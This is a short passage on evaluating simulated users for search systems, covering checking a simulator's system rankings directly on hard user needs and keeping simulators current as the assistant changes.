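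The developer should also run the search system on both sets and compare the scores separately for the needs where real users did badly. In *AutoSim*, a misleading simulator differed from a good one only on those needs. The classifier can't replace this step. *AutoSim* cites an evaluation toolkit in which a simulator's resemblance to people did little to predict whether it would rank systems correctly, so a developer who needs to rank systems has to check the simulator's ranking directly.

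A simulator that passes now may fail later. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. If the honeymooners learn that the search box understands full sentences, a simulator trained on last year's keyword queries will be out of date.
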